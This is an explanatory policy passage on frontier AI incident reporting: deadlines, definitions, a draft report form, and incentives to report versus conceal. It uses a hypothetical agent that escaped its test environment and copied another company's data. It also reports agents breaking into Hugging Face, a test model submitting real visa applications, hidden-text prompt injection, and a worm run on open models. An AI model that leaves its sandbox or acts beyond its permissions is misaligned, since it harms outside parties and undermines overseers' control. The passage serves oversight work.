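Governments first have to decide which AI incidents must be reported. California's law mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury or show a much greater risk of catastrophe. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Californian officials said the breach did not meet their threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI did notify the EU. The brief recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

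Deadlines differ as well:

| Rule | Time allowed | Larkfield's deadline, if the event counts |
|---|---|---|
| New York law | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Saturday 6 March |
| California law, no immediate danger to life | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

The White House's AI task force also said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Larkfield's lawyers could spend the first day after an incident working out whom to notify.

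None of these rules ensures that the payroll company hears about the breach from its own government. For that, governments need to agree on which office receives reports, when it must alert another country, and how it protects secrets such as a security hole that nobody has repaired yet. A useful G20 commitment might read like this (the wording is invented):

> By 31 December 2028, each member will require AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, will name one office to receive the reports, and will alert any affected country within 24 hours of receiving a report.

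If governments promised to notify each other of AI incidents, anyone could check later whether they had kept the promise. Governments quickly agreed to a similar duty after the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986. By September they had negotiated a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and the United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that month. They accepted this duty before there was a finished technical standard, since international experts didn't add a common severity scale until 1990. But radiation from Chernobyl had set off alarms in Sweden before Moscow admitted anything. A stolen file leaves no such trace abroad, so an AI incident is easier to hide.

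#### What the standard must specify

A standard would have to define "serious incident" so that two companies would apply the term in the same way. One starting point is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, which call AI "super intelligence". The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

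Larkfield's case fits the definition of a control incident, but others are harder to classify. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The State Department processed none of them. Companies might disagree about whether to call these actions significant or classify them as software errors. The agencies leave severity scores to future work.

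The definition also excludes actions that an attacker tells the agent to take, for example through hidden text on a web page. Larkfield may need weeks to find out whether an attacker did this. If it could wait for the answer before deciding whether to report, the 72-hour deadline would have little effect. The standard should therefore require a first report while the cause is still unknown.

| Item | What the standard must settle | Larkfield's first report |
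|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Whether it starts with suspicion or proof | Monday 1 March, 9 a.m., when the engineer saw the logs |
| System | How to identify the model, its tools and its permissions | Test version of the agent, with internet access by mistake |
| Event | A fixed list of categories | Left the test environment; copied another company's data |
| Severity | A scale with examples for each level | Level 3 of 5: outside system breached, no injuries |
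| Cause | When "unknown" is acceptable, and for how long | Unknown; full report due in 30 days |
| Evidence | Which records to keep, and for how long | The agent's commands and written reasoning, kept for two years |
| Repair | Who must fix what, and by when | Internet access closed; new test by 15 March |

GovAI's recommendations cover several of these items, including plans to fix failures and the records developers must preserve. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company responsible. Without them, the German company might find the break-in but never learn who caused it.

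At SC 42's average pace, a project that started in December 2026 would produce a standard in about June 2030. The safety institutes could publish a common form much sooner, try it on past incidents and pass the tested version to ISO and IEC. For example, two institutes could independently rate the severity of the visa applications to see whether the scale needs better examples.

A common form also lets companies learn from one another. Suppose a flaw in a widely used tool lets agents escape, and each of eight developers has a 5% chance of discovering it in any month. A developer working alone would take 20 months on average to find it. If all eight share their reports, the chance that at least one finds it in a given month is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and the average falls to about three months.

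#### Who enforces it

Neither the G20 nor ISO could punish Larkfield for deleting the files, and a certifier would not notice an incident that had been left out of the log. Enforcement falls to national regulators, who need to ensure that a company loses less by reporting an incident than by hiding it.

Suppose reporting costs Larkfield $10 million in lost customers and legal claims. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the truth comes out, in which case it loses the same $10 million and pays a fine of *F* million. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

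10 < 0.2 × (10 + *F*), which means *F* > 40.

The fine would have to exceed $40 million, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Regulators could also lower the cost of reporting or raise the chance of discovery. GovAI suggests trying a "safe harbour" that would protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences. If that protection halved the cost of reporting to $5 million, a fine of just over $15 million would be enough. Better records and a way for victims to file reports might raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 60%. With both changes, silence would cost at least $6 million on average, so Larkfield would do better to report even without a fine.

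A safe harbour could let a careless company avoid liability for repeated failures by reporting them promptly. Regulators could limit the protection to incidents that a company reports on time and then repairs. For serious cases, GovAI also wants an independent investigation, which EU rules do not require. Without one, the company that caused an incident would decide what other developers could learn from it.

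Researchers disagree about which AI systems the duty to report incidents should cover. Most current rules concern the developers of frontier models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and the agents people build with them also urgently need independent reporting. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available AI models to run a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm changed its strategy as it moved between devices.

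If criminals released such a worm, the company that trained the model might never find out, because the model would run on other people's computers. The first reports would have to come from victims, security researchers or the companies that host the infected machines. They could use the same form as Larkfield, but many would have no logs to attach and no idea which model was involved. Regulators would also receive many more false alarms, and somebody would have to pay staff to sort them.
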